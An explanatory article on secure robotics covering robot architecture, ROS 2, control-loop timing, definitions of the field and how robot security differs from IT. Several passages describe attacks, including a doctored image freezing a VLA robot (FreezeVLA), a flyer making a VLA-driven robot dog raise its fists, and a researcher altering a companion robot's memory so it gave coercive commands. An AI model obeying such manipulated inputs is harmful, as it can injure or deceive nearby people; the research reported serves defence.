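# Secure Robotics: Cybersecurity Controls for Robots and Embodied AI

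## The parts of a robot and the basic terms of security

Secure robotics is the field that protects robots and embodied AI from attack. It treats security (protection against deliberate interference), physical safety and human trust as one problem. Most of its vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, but those terms are hard to apply to a robot without knowing roughly how it works.

*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot as a system of systems, with sensors to perceive the surroundings, actuators (mostly motors) to act on them, and computation in between. The computation usually runs on several computers, connected by different kinds of cable and radio.

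### One command, from camera to motor

*MABEL* (Cheng, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) describes a research robot that is a convenient example because its designs and software are published in full. The robot weighs 62 kilograms and has a wheeled base, a lift, a moving head and two seven-joint arms. Its parts cost about US$8,000. Suppose it has to pick up a small object and put it on a plate. It did this without a human operator in 8 of 10 trials.

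The path begins at the cameras, a stereo pair on the head and one on each wrist, and at sensors that measure the position of every joint. Their readings go to the host, the robot's main computer. There a planner turns the readings into an intended movement. In many robots the planner is a hand-written program that calculates a path. In MABEL's trials it was a learned policy, a neural network that Cheng and colleagues trained on recordings of a person doing the task through the robot. The policy takes in three small images and the last second of joint positions, and it puts out 120 sets of joint targets, enough for four seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first second and the policy then computes a fresh list. (A vision-language-action, or VLA, model does a similar job but also takes instructions in words.)

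Before the targets reach the motors, a whole-body controller replaces each arm movement with the nearest one that respects the joint and speed limits and keeps a margin against collision. A separate rule slows the base as the lift rises, to keep the robot from tipping over. Cheng and colleagues added these checks to prevent accidents, but the checks would also limit the effect of a hostile command, unless it entered the control path at a later point and bypassed them.

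All these programs exchange data through middleware. The best-known middleware in robotics is ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an operating system. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains its main patterns. Each functional unit is a node. A camera node publishes images to a named channel, called a topic, and any node that needs the images subscribes to it. Nodes use services for requests that need a reply, and actions for long jobs such as driving across a building. Actions report progress and can be cancelled. The messages commonly travel over DDS, the Data Distribution Service, a messaging standard with its own security extension.

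Publishing in ROS 2 is anonymous, and a developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system. This makes it easier to find bugs, but it also lets an intruder on the same network watch any topic, unless the designers have set up ROS 2's access rules.

An Ethernet cable connects MABEL's host to two small circuit boards, one for the base and one for the upper body. Their processors run firmware, the low-level software stored on a robot's boards and motor controllers. Firmware passes commands to the motors and sends measurements back to the host. Messages between the boards and motors travel over a controller area network (CAN). CAN is a bus, meaning that many devices share the same wires instead of each needing its own cable.

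The last step in moving a robot's joint is to turn the joint target into electric current. In *MEVION* (2026), a two-armed research machine, software on an ordinary PC computes the current from the commanded joint angle and adds enough torque to hold the arm up against gravity. *AhaRobot* (2025) assigns the equivalent work for its arms, head and lift to five microcontrollers and uses a separate motor controller for the wheels. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) divides the work at a higher level, running the learned policy on a separate workstation while a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, handles the hardware on board. Robots therefore have much the same parts in different places, and two parts joined by a cable inside one robot's chassis may communicate over a network in another.

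### How fast the loop runs

A robot makes each movement through a long series of corrections rather than a single command. A controller compares sensor measurements with a target, computes an output, and sends it to the motors. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called a control loop. The usual ROS 2 framework for such loops is ros2_control, whose *Getting Started* guide lists three steps in each pass: read from the hardware, update the controllers, and write the result back.

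Control speeds vary a lot, even within one machine. MABEL's policy spaces its targets at 30 per second. The control loop in the Humble release of ros2_control runs 100 times per second by default, while the Panda, a research arm made by Franka, needs a loop that runs 1,000 times per second.

Every millisecond, the Panda's internal controller sends its state to an external computer and must receive a command in return. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* requires the network trip in both directions, the external computer's calculation and the arm's own processing to take less than one millisecond in total. The arm discards a command that arrives late. For a planned motion, it then continues at the last commanded acceleration, and it stops after 20 missed commands in a row.

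Langella, Risi and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive*, measured how well ordinary software keeps to this budget. With the official ROS 2 driver, the external computer typically needed 0.065 milliseconds, but the worst pass took 2.174 milliseconds, and the arm received no fresh command in 5.91% of its cycles. A bare program without ROS 2 missed 0.18% of cycles. Much of the problem arose because the clocks in the computer and the arm were not synchronised and drifted in and out of step. When Langella and colleagues moved the communication into a separate thread, the ROS 2 driver's share of missed cycles fell to 0.41%.

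Nobody was attacking the arm in these tests, but by their calculation, at a joint speed of one radian per second, a timing error of four millionths of a second in one position command could exceed the arm's limits on how quickly acceleration can change. General-purpose software is part of the cause. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* explains that the normal Linux kernel favours throughput and is poorly suited to controlling hardware. Any security check inside such a loop has to fit into the same millisecond. Checks higher up the path can take much longer, since a delay of a few milliseconds hardly affects a policy that computes a new list once a second.

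### Links to the operator and the cloud

MABEL's operator wears a headset that sends head and hand positions to the robot 60 times a second and shows video from the robot's cameras. Phone and browser apps use the same interface. The headset can connect through the robot's own Wi-Fi hotspot, a local network or the internet, and the delay depends on the route. Cheng and colleagues measured a camera-to-eye delay of 137 milliseconds over the hotspot and estimated about 260 milliseconds through a relay on a public cloud server. The software drops old commands instead of queuing them, so the robot doesn't work through a backlog after a bad connection.

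The operator and the learned policy send commands through the same interface to the same whole-body controller. The designers chose this so that demonstrations pass through exactly the path that later executes the policy. As a result, an intruder who could send commands as the operator could control the robot's base, lift, arms and hands.

Commercial robots commonly also connect to the maker's cloud. Zhu and colleagues describe service robots that fetch commands and updates from there, and factory robots that depend on fleet-management services. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, add telemetry (the robot's reports on its own condition), remote diagnostics and the data that makers collect to train new models. Because an update replaces software further down the path, whoever controls the update service may be able to change the robot's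 behaviour without being near it.

### Robots and embodied AI

The terms "robotics" and "embodied AI" overlap, and people often swap them. Feng and colleagues use "robotics" for the engineering of all physical robots, whether fixed, preprogrammed, remotely operated or learning-based. "Embodied AI" is narrower in one way and wider in another. It refers to agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop with their surroundings. They perceive, reason, act and then perceive the results.

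A factory arm that repeats a stored welding path is therefore a robot but not embodied AI. A learned agent that acts only inside a simulator may be embodied AI even though it has no robot. MABEL is a teleoperated robot when a person in the headset sends commands to its interface, and an embodied AI system when the learned policy sends them. Because a simulated arm cannot physically hit anyone, secure robotics uses "embodied AI" only for learned systems that act through a physical robot.

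A defender of the welding arm has to protect its firmware, its bus and perhaps a network connection. A learned system has all of these plus a model whose output depends on what the cameras show, so an attacker may be able to mislead the model without breaking into any computer.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally has three aims. The first is confidentiality, which means that only permitted people can read the information. MABEL's head camera streams video to its operator, and in a home that video would show the rooms and the people in them. A stranger watching the stream would breach confidentiality even if every motor still worked.

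Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy information, including programs. Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstration on the MiR-100, a wheeled transport robot. Its laser scanners feed a small safety computer that cuts power to the motors when an object comes too close. The Wi-Fi hotspot and the safety computer still had their default passwords, and nothing separated the hotspot from the robot's internal network. An outsider could therefore replace the safety program with an altered one. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same weakness exposed the emergency stop. Zhu and colleagues report that robots of this kind carry up to 250 kilograms. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

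Availability means that a system works when someone needs it. An attack on availability is called a denial of service. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term to include merely delaying a system's operations. A short delay is a nuisance on an office computer, but the Panda arm halts after 20 late commands in a row, or about a fiftieth of a second. Whether that halt is harmless depends on what the arm is holding and who is beneath it.

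### Flaws, identities and safeguards

NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* defines the term as a weakness, in a system or its procedures, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The MiR-100's unchanged passwords fit this definition, although they involved no programming error.

Once a vulnerability is public, it may receive a CVE number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. MITRE's *About CVE Identifiers* gives the format as the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2014-12345, together with a short description and references. A manufacturer, a hospital and a researcher can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw, but they can't judge from it how serious the flaw is. A robot with few CVE numbers is not necessarily secure, because it may be that few people have looked for flaws in it.

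Authentication establishes who or what is sending a message, and authorisation determines what that sender may do. A robot might authenticate both an operator and a technician, then allow the operator to drive it and only the technician to change its speed limit. Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A default password is weak authentication because anyone can look it up. A robot that lets every logged-in user replace the safety program has faulty authorisation, even if its passwords are strong. ROS 2 provides for both, and Macenski and colleagues write that its access policies "define who can communicate about what".

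NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. MABEL's attack surface includes the hotspot, the headset, phone and browser apps, the cloud relay, and the sockets and wiring on its body. Its cameras are also part of it, because an attacker can cause an effect without logging in. Physical access matters more for robots than for servers in a locked room. Zhu and colleagues often find exposed network and USB ports on robots, some of which drive around unattended in places where anyone can walk up to them.

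A security control is a technical, physical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Examples include a password, a locked cover over a USB port and a rule about who may install updates. Haskard, Herath and Assaad sort such measures into five layers of the robot system. The term "control" is awkward in robotics because a controller is also the device that moves an arm. In their glossary, Stouffer and colleagues use "control" alone to mean the equipment that runs a physical process, and "security controls" to mean the safeguards.

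That equipment is operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world, such as factory controllers, building automation and transport systems. Information technology (IT) collects, communicates and processes data. NIST published its handbook on OT in September 2023 and began revising it in January 2026. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) includes artificial intelligence and cloud services among the proposed additions. Zhu and colleagues find both kinds of technology inside one robot. In MABEL, the motors and their boards are OT, the Wi-Fi and the cloud relay are IT, and a single Ethernet cable connects the two.

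## What counts as secure robotics

A robot like MABEL, with IT and OT joined by one cable, does not clearly belong to any existing security team. An IT department understands the Wi-Fi and a plant engineer understands the motors, but neither usually has to consider how people nearby will react to the robot. Researchers who use the term "secure robotics" want one field to cover all of this, but they disagree about how broad that field should be.

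### Definitions from 2016 to 2026

Daniel Lofaro used "secure robotics" as the title of a three-page conference paper in 2016. According to Haskard, Herath and Assaad in *Secure Robotics* (2022), Lofaro was concerned with malicious acts "to, on, or with robots". This includes both attacking a robot and using one as a weapon. Lofaro identified the operating system, the embedded applications and physical access as ways to attack a robot. One of the biggest worries was the internal network that carries commands from the main computer to the motors. *Cryptobotics* had already raised the problem in 2015, describing a "happy naivety" in robotics, in which developers assumed that people who understood robots meant well.

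Haskard and colleagues broadened secure robotics into an "umbrella term" that does for robots what "cybersecurity" does for IT. They say its purpose is to establish or restore trust in robots and embodied AI. They link security to trust through two definitions of trust from research on human-robot interaction, both of which depend on whether a robot's behaviour matches the person's interests. A robot under an intruder's control may no longer behave in line with those interests, so keeping intruders out should support trust.

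Their hypothesis that security controls "may increase" trust is reasonable, and they call for research to test it. Their definition of secure robotics broadens within nine pages. In the abstract, the aim is to improve the cybersecurity of robots. The conclusion adds trust and "engineering optimisation", which in their account means also using security logs to improve the robot's performance. That is a useful by-product, but it has little to do with protection from attack.

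Another article called *Secure Robotics*, Haskard and Herath's 2025 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, places the field where robot safety, human trust and cybersecurity meet. Safety is now an equal part of the definition and covers harm from malfunctions as well as attacks. In a podcast interview, Secured by Galah Cyber's *Secure Robotics* (2024), Haskard said the original plan was to build and test security controls that would also make robots safer. Herath, who leads the laboratory where Haskard does this research, replied that they needed to consider trust too.

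The 2025 article also proposes a model for evaluating robots. In the interview, Haskard explained that it combines the domains into one measure, the "R value", for a particular operating context. A vacuum cleaner in a data centre that holds secret files would need a much higher R value than the same machine in a living room. Priorities also depend on the context, so for a healthcare robot, patient safety comes first.

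*Ready or not, robots are here* (David, 2025), a sponsored article about a product from Haskard's company, Bluerydge, lists the ingredients as "safety, ethical and human factors". In it, a higher R value means that the system must be more secure, so R is a requirement that depends on the setting. But Haskard also spoke of R as something a robot achieves. A working method would need one number for the target and another for the result.

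Any composite score can also hide a low mark for one component. Suppose an assessor marks safety, security and trust out of ten and adds the marks. A robot with 3 for safety and 9 for each of the others gets 21, the same as a robot with 7 for all three. Giving safety more weight in a hospital reduces this problem, but only a minimum mark for each component removes it.

*Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks* (Morgan, Herath and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a half-day workshop at a human-robot interaction conference in Edinburgh. It defines secure robotics as the synthesis of trust, safety and security into "a unified and interdependent set of design requirements". Under this definition, the term refers to properties of a particular machine, which a designer can check. One demanding requirement is that the robot should be able to operate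 safely even while under attack.

Morgan and colleagues also call security the foundation of trust and safety, which fits poorly with the term "interdependent". The robot-security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches similarly says in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), "Robots are only safe if secure." But a secure robot may still be unsafe, for example if it hits someone because its engineers miscalculated its stopping distance.

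Feng and colleagues define safety in embodied AI almost as broadly, without using the word "trust". For them, it is the ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent despite random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and model errors. They suggest a measure for each property. For recoverability, testers would inject a fault and record how often, and how quickly, the robot completes its fallback routine. These properties are easier to test than trust. None of them clearly covers a stolen conversation, though the survey deals with private data elsewhere.

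### Why safety and security overlap

Safety usually deals with accidents and security with deliberate acts. Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, instead uses "safety" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and "security" for keeping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.

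Laser interference with a distance sensor fits both categories. The sensor, a LiDAR, fires short pulses of laser light and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return. An echo that returns after 20 billionths of a second indicates an obstacle about three metres away. If light from another source reaches the detector at the wrong moment, the calculated distance may be wrong. Giaretta and Loutfi (2024), in *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots*, cite attacks that hide real objects from a LiDAR and others that make it report objects that don't exist.

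Feng and colleagues class such an attack as both a security incident, because someone intends it, and a safety incident, because it can cause a collision. They add that an unlucky reflection can produce the same failure. Whatever the cause, the robot has to detect that its distance readings are unreliable and respond safely, probably long before anyone can find out whether there was an attacker.

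The cause matters more when engineers estimate risk. Suppose a robot carries two sensors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. That figure no longer applies if an attacker interferes with both sensors at once, because the failures then have a common cause. The attacker can also wait until someone is standing in the robot's path. A robot that is very safe against random faults may therefore be easy to make dangerous on purpose.

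### The neighbouring fields

Functional safety engineering protects against hardware failures and software faults. Under standards such as IEC 61508, engineers identify the hazards and set how reliable each safety function must be. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks how this can work when a robot's behaviour may change after it goes on sale. If a new AI model alters the braking distance, the assessment of the old model may no longer apply. Secure robotics must also establish who sent the new model.

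Operational technology (OT) security is the most closely related field. Haskard and colleagues compare older robots with the supervisory systems that run power grids, which became exposed as operators connected them to wider networks. Alias Robotics argues that robots cannot be secured "the same way" as other OT, because they have their own networks and safety requirements, and because industrial tools for monitoring network traffic generally don't cover them. The company has a commercial reason to make this argument, but home robots do lack the fences and trained staff that surround much factory equipment.

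Privacy concerns what happens to personal data, even when everyone who reads it has permission. Good security is necessary for privacy but can't guarantee it, since a robot maker may securely store recordings it should never have collected.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs that make an AI model go wrong. It falls within secure robotics when the model's output controls physical movement. The Robot Report describes FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single doctored image left a robot unresponsive to further instructions. During such an attack, the camera, model and controller may all still be working, so a monitor that only checks each component for failure would not raise an alarm.

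### Cases at the edge of the definition

Eiliko is a talking companion robot made by Energize Lab. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported an investigation by The Verge. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. Energize Lab's service had also analysed conversations to record users' relationships and personality traits, including, in one case, that a woman felt isolated and found it hard to trust her family. When a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. The service also kept photographs of children at web addresses that anyone could open. It had no effective check on who could read or change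 each user's records.

None of this required a fault in the robot's movements, so a definition limited to physical harm by the machine would exclude it. Azdoufal could also change data as well as read it. After Azdoufal altered the memory of the reporter's robot, the robot told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards held, and the robot still warned against getting into a stranger's car. According to Azdoufal, an attacker could have made such changes to every robot at once. A child who obeys a robot's instructions can come to physical harm even if the robot never moves, so the altered speech is a safety problem too.

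On their own, the exposed transcripts are a confidentiality failure. They still belong in secure robotics because a robot in the home collected the data and the cloud service is part of the robot system. But the remedy is the same access control that any company with customer accounts needs.

A robot may send recordings to its maker without any break-in, because the maker designed it to. This issue has come up over the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Whether the transfer breaches confidentiality depends on who may give permission to read the data, and the owner and the maker may disagree about that. If the owner knew and agreed, it is a privacy issue, but if the maker concealed the transfer, the owner has good reason to treat the maker as an adversary and block the traffic. Definitions that begin with an intruder handle this case badly. It works better to ask, as Haskard and colleagues do about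 trust, whether the robot's behaviour matches the person's interests.

A printed sign that misleads a robot's camera is an attack if somebody put it there for that purpose, even though nobody has broken into a computer. In the podcast interview, Herath described how researchers misled a Tesla's self-driving software with stickers on the road, and concluded that secure robotics is "a bit broader than just cybersecurity". The host, Cole Cornford, recalled taxi drivers who put traffic cones on Waymo's driverless cars. The cars sensibly stopped in response to the cones, so the drivers could disable them by exploiting their caution. Cornford's guests compared this to a denial-of-service attack.

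Herath also recalled the death of a Volkswagen factory worker who entered a robot's area without following the procedure, after which the robot started up. There was no attacker. The 2025 definition includes this case because it covers robot safety in general. A definition based on protection from attack would exclude it, and is more useful because if every robot accident counts as a failure of secure robotics, the term means little more than good robot engineering. Functional safety already has methods for accidents like this one. Security still matters to the investigation, because investigators need logs that an intruder could not have altered to rule out an attack.

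### Whether trust belongs in the definition

Trust helps with the case of hidden telemetry, but it is the hardest part of the definition to make precise. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) finds no consensus on what trust means in human-robot interaction. A common definition is willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to turn out well. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a literature review, warns that researchers often misapply the concept.

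Haskard and colleagues themselves shift between two meanings of trust. Their opening definitions describe a person's belief about a robot, but they later write that the essence of trust is integrity, meaning how far one can rely on the correctness of the information a system supplies. They took this definition of integrity from an international standard for aircraft radio navigation, where it describes equipment. The first meaning is trust and the second is closer to trustworthiness, and one can rise while the other falls.

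For example, when the Verge reporter asked Eiliko whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." A user who believed this would have trusted the robot more without being any better protected. If secure robotics aimed simply to increase trust, that reply would count as a security measure. Steven Furnell, a professor of cyber security at the University of Nottingham, warns of a related danger: people who learn to trust a companion robot give attackers another way to exploit them. He raises this in the abstract of a November 2026 talk for CRANE's *Safe and Secure Robotics SIG*, a UK research group.

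Haskard argues for including trust by analogy with online banking. People were once unwilling to enter card details on a website, and years of better security changed their minds. The analogy explains why a robot maker should want good security, but it doesn't show that customers' confidence is a good measure of that security.

Morgan and colleagues offer a better version, "calibrated" trust, which matches what the robot can do and how well its makers protect it. Designers should let people find out what a robot records, who can control it and whether something has gone wrong, and people should trust it less when the answers are bad. Limiting the definition to calibrated trust keeps it from becoming so wide that it covers marketing.

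### A discipline or a new name

The best case for a separate discipline is that robots have security problems that other computers lack. One is keeping the robot's body intact during an attack, which Giaretta and Loutfi call embodiment integrity. They compare two imagined robots. If an intruder switches off a wheeled robot's arm, the robot can't pick anything up, but it can still drive safely. If an intruder tampers with a walking humanoid's gyroscope, the robot may fall over. Slowing the gyroscope's messages might be enough to cause a fall, and would be harder to detect.

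The right response to an attack also depends on the robot's body. If an attacker makes one wheel of a four-wheeled robot spin too fast, the control software might speed up the opposite wheel to hold the course or, failing that, stop the other three so that the robot turns on the spot instead of driving into somebody. Securing an office network involves no equivalent decision. Giaretta and Loutfi work from thought experiments, though, and while their problem is new, they rely largely on existing frameworks, fitting their proposals into NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems.

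The field also has some institutions. Carnegie Mellon University has a Robotics Security and Privacy Initiative and planned a two-day workshop for July 2025. Mayoral-Vilches organised another on humanoid robots for a conference in Seoul that autumn, and CRANE's group launched in April 2026 and planned a research agenda for 2030. These gatherings are small; Morgan and colleagues expected 30 to 40 people at theirs. The technical literature includes *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021), a 129-page monograph that covers game theory, intrusion detection and security metrics.

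The trust-based definition has narrower support. Herath co-authored all three versions published since 2022, and Collaborative Robotics Lab's *Adam Haskard* identifies Haskard as a doctoral candidate and a co-founder of Bluerydge, which promotes a product based on the R value. These ties don't make their ideas wrong, but independent groups have taken up the problem more clearly than they have adopted this definition.

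Sceptics can reply that the problem is familiar. Matellán, Rodríguez-Lera and Balsa expect robotics to repeat what happened to the computer industry when the internet spread. Furnell describes a robot as "ultimately yet another technology device", released with flaws and owned by people who neglect its maintenance. Intertek lists what regulation now expects from robot makers, including protected firmware, controlled and logged updates, and authentication for safety functions. Apart from a line about the interface between AI software and actuators, the list would apply to many other connected products.

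Combining safety with security is not unique to robotics either. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) describes a way to put all three into one requirements document, using established techniques such as breaking a job into subtasks. Haskard and colleagues themselves organise much of their 2022 survey around govern, protect, detect and respond, four activities that the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, set out for systems and data in general.

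The sceptics are mostly right about the methods, and secure robotics is for now a specialism within operational technology (OT) and product security. Its one largely distinct problem is how a machine should behave during an attack, when it may be moving, carrying a patient or balancing on two legs. Secure robotics would have a stronger claim to be a separate discipline if researchers could show that its methods find dangerous flaws that a competent OT or product-security assessment misses.

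## How security controls for robots differ from those for conventional IT

A robot maker can take most of its security controls from conventional IT, but some IT controls work badly or even cause harm in a machine that moves. The argument for treating robots differently has six premises: an attack can injure someone, controls must meet real-time deadlines, cutting the power may be dangerous, strangers can touch the robot, its sensors take in data from surroundings that can't be trusted, and robots stay in use for a long time and are patched late. Some premises are much stronger than others, and engineers in operational technology (OT) have dealt with several of them for decades.

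### An attack can injure someone

Zhu and colleagues observe that ordinary information security rarely focuses on the physical consequences of a breach, but many robots are designed to work in close contact with people. When they wrote in 2021, safety rules for robots were already strict but did not yet require security measures. A maker could therefore follow the safety rules and still leave a default password on the computer that stops the motors.

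Attacks on office computers can also injure people. An intruder who changes a dose in a hospital's records may kill a patient, but a nurse or pharmacist has a chance to notice the error first. A false command to a robot arm can reach the motors within milliseconds, without any person checking it.

The number of dangerous robot flaws is harder to establish. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which covers 1,134 assessed records. The group judged that 81 of the 255 robot-specific records (31.8%) describe flaws that could seriously affect physical safety. The analysis rates possible harm and does not count attacks. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew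 of no major public attack on a humanoid when they reviewed humanoid security in *SoK*.

VicOne, a company that specialises in security for vehicles and robots, helped to build the database, and CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* names VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the community's DEF CON event. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the programme "vendor-neutral". A security company benefits if robots look insecure, which is a better reason to check the group's judgements about how dangerous the flaws are than to doubt that they exist.

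### Controls must meet deadlines

A company can usually tolerate a few seconds' delay in detecting unusual activity on its network. Surve and colleagues point out that a robot's control loops for walking and handling objects often complete a cycle in under 10 milliseconds, so a robot may fall over long before a detector that slow reacts.

In a hypothetical example, a robot's control loop runs 1,000 times per second (1 kHz), so each pass has one millisecond. Checking three messages per pass at 0.2 milliseconds each takes 60% of that time, leaving 0.4 milliseconds to read the sensors, compute the movement and send the commands. If each check occasionally takes twice as long, the checks need 1.2 milliseconds and the loop misses its deadline. An office server with the same occasional delay would still seem fast to its users.

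Designers can often avoid this problem by moving the check to a slower stage. MABEL's learned policy produces a list once a second, so running the same 0.2-millisecond check on each list would take only 0.02% of the time. But it would miss an intruder who entered the control path after that stage.

Attackers can also use delay itself to cause harm. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes attacks that destabilise a networked control system even though every sensor value remains correct. A check that looks only for altered messages would miss them. Timing is especially important for legged robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that small changes in the timing of a four-legged robot's steps may look harmless but gradually make it lose its balance, particularly on stairs or after a slip.

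The best experimental evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*. They ran a disruptive program on the same computer as a robot's control software. The program had no special privileges and a lower priority than every other task, but it competed with them for shared resources such as the processor's cache, which delayed a few selected tasks. The delays caused a real robot arm to hit a table and drop the can it was carrying. A small wheeled robot drove into a wall because its software checked that the obstacle map was recent but not that the map and the robot's estimated position came from the same moment. In repeated trials, the method succeeded 61% to 86% of the time, depending on the robot and on whether the scene was changing.

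Surve and colleagues cite this study as showing that interference broke the 1 kHz balance loop of a humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, and made it fall. But Li and colleagues mention neither a 1 kHz loop nor a fall in their paper. They tested the OP3 only by connecting its control software, running on a real computer, to a simulated robot, and they list two timing problems in that software. The study's evidence that timing interference can cause physical harm comes from the collisions of the arm and the wheeled robot, not from a humanoid falling.

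A security control can be designed to work within real-time deadlines. Real-time software runs its tasks on a regular schedule, so an attacker may be able to work out when a critical task will run. The usual defences make the schedule less predictable, but Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* that these typically neglect the effect on the machine's control. Their method varies the timing only as much as the deadlines and the controller allow. In their experiments, it significantly reduced exposure to attack and kept control quality acceptable.

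Detection also has a deadline, which depends on the robot's speed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector needs 2 seconds to recognise an attack on a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second. The robot travels 3 metres before the detector raises the alarm, and then still has to brake. Cutting that distance to 30 centimetres would require either detection within 0.2 seconds or a speed of 0.15 metres per second. A proximity sensor that stops the robot for any obstacle is better protection here because it doesn't have to detect an attack.

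A security mechanism that misses the control deadline can still stop a slow attack. An intruder may spend hours on a robot's network before moving a motor, and one physical attack that Surve and colleagues describe took minutes to shift a self-driving system's estimate of its position by more than 10 metres. A detector that needs two seconds would be fast enough for either. Surve and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a mechanism that misses the deadline only helps investigators afterwards.

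### Cutting the power may be dangerous

An IT department can switch off an office computer that behaves suspiciously and usually lose no more than some work, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody.

The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, holds itself to the glass by suction. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that it accepted Bluetooth commands without authentication, so someone nearby could switch off its suction motors while it was on a window. Better authentication would prevent this, but cutting all power would still be an unsafe way for a defender to respond to other attacks, because it would also make the robot fall.

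Li and colleagues' experiments show that the harm an attack does depends heavily on the robot's body. Besides the selective delays, they tried a crude attack that overloaded the computer. The wheeled robot's software detected that its sensor data was out of date and set the speed to zero, which usually saved the robot. The same kind of overload could crash a drone, because a drone can't stop in mid-air and wait.

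For most robots now in use, though, stopping is a sensible default. A wheeled transport robot generally stays where it is when its motors lose power, and many factory arms have brakes that hold their joints. Stopping is most likely to be unsafe for robots that balance, fly, climb or carry people. Even a wheeled robot can stop in a bad place, such as a fire exit, so designers have to choose a safe state for each machine and task. They must also ensure the robot can reach that state during an attack, for example with a hardware stop that doesn't depend on the main computer.

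### Strangers can touch the machine

Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less", because people can walk up to them in hospitals, factories and public places.

The new database gives this premise less support than one might expect. Only 8 of its 1,134 assessed records describe flaws that require physical access to the hardware, while 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby. The count probably understates physical risk, because a design choice such as an uncovered USB port may never get its own record. Still, a maker that spent most of its security budget on locks and tamper seals would leave most of the known flaws open. Strangers can also get close to phones, cash machines and laptops, and the makers of those devices have developed controls for that exposure.

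Strangers can get physically close to a robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over a Unitree G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range, without a password. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, and Unitree's cloud service did not check who owned a robot before releasing its secret key. A firewall between a company and the internet does not stop a visitor in the lobby from using a phone to attack a robot over Bluetooth. Yet *Robot cybersecurity, a review* (2022) found that groups using ROS concentrated their protection mostly on the perimeter.

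### The surroundings are an untrusted input

At a 2026 security conference in Taiwan, VicOne's researchers showed a robot dog whose vision-language-action (VLA) model they had trained to respond to a picture of a smiling woman with a heart gesture and to a picture of a boxer with a fighting pose. When they placed a conference flyer with large, combative phrases in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists (iThome, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, 2026).

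VicOne trained the model and designed the flyer, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it would work on a typical robot. Conventional IT also has to handle input from strangers, which every public website receives and every email filter screens.

A website can reject a date of birth that contains letters, but a robot can't screen out a misleading flyer the same way, because a photograph of the flyer is still a valid photograph. Authentication can confirm that the picture came from the robot's own camera, but not that the scene hasn't been set up to mislead the robot. Chatbots that read web pages have much the same problem, so it separates learned systems from conventional software more than it separates robots from IT. Unlike a chatbot, a robot also responds with physical movement.

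### Robots live long and get patches late

Industrial robots ideally run without stopping, and Zhu and colleagues report that manufacturers don't commonly supply regular updates. A new robot can also contain old parts. A July advisory from JVN (2026), a Japanese service that publishes software flaws, describes a robot that anyone could connect to and operate without logging in. Its third-party communications module also had a flaw that was assigned a CVE number in 2021.

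The Robotic Hacking Community found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot-specific vulnerability records in its database, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the rest may have undocumented fixes, so the true share is probably higher. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that robot makers often leave flaws unpatched for years because securing a robot is complex and expensive. Both findings suggest that owners need protection that works while a flaw remains unpatched.

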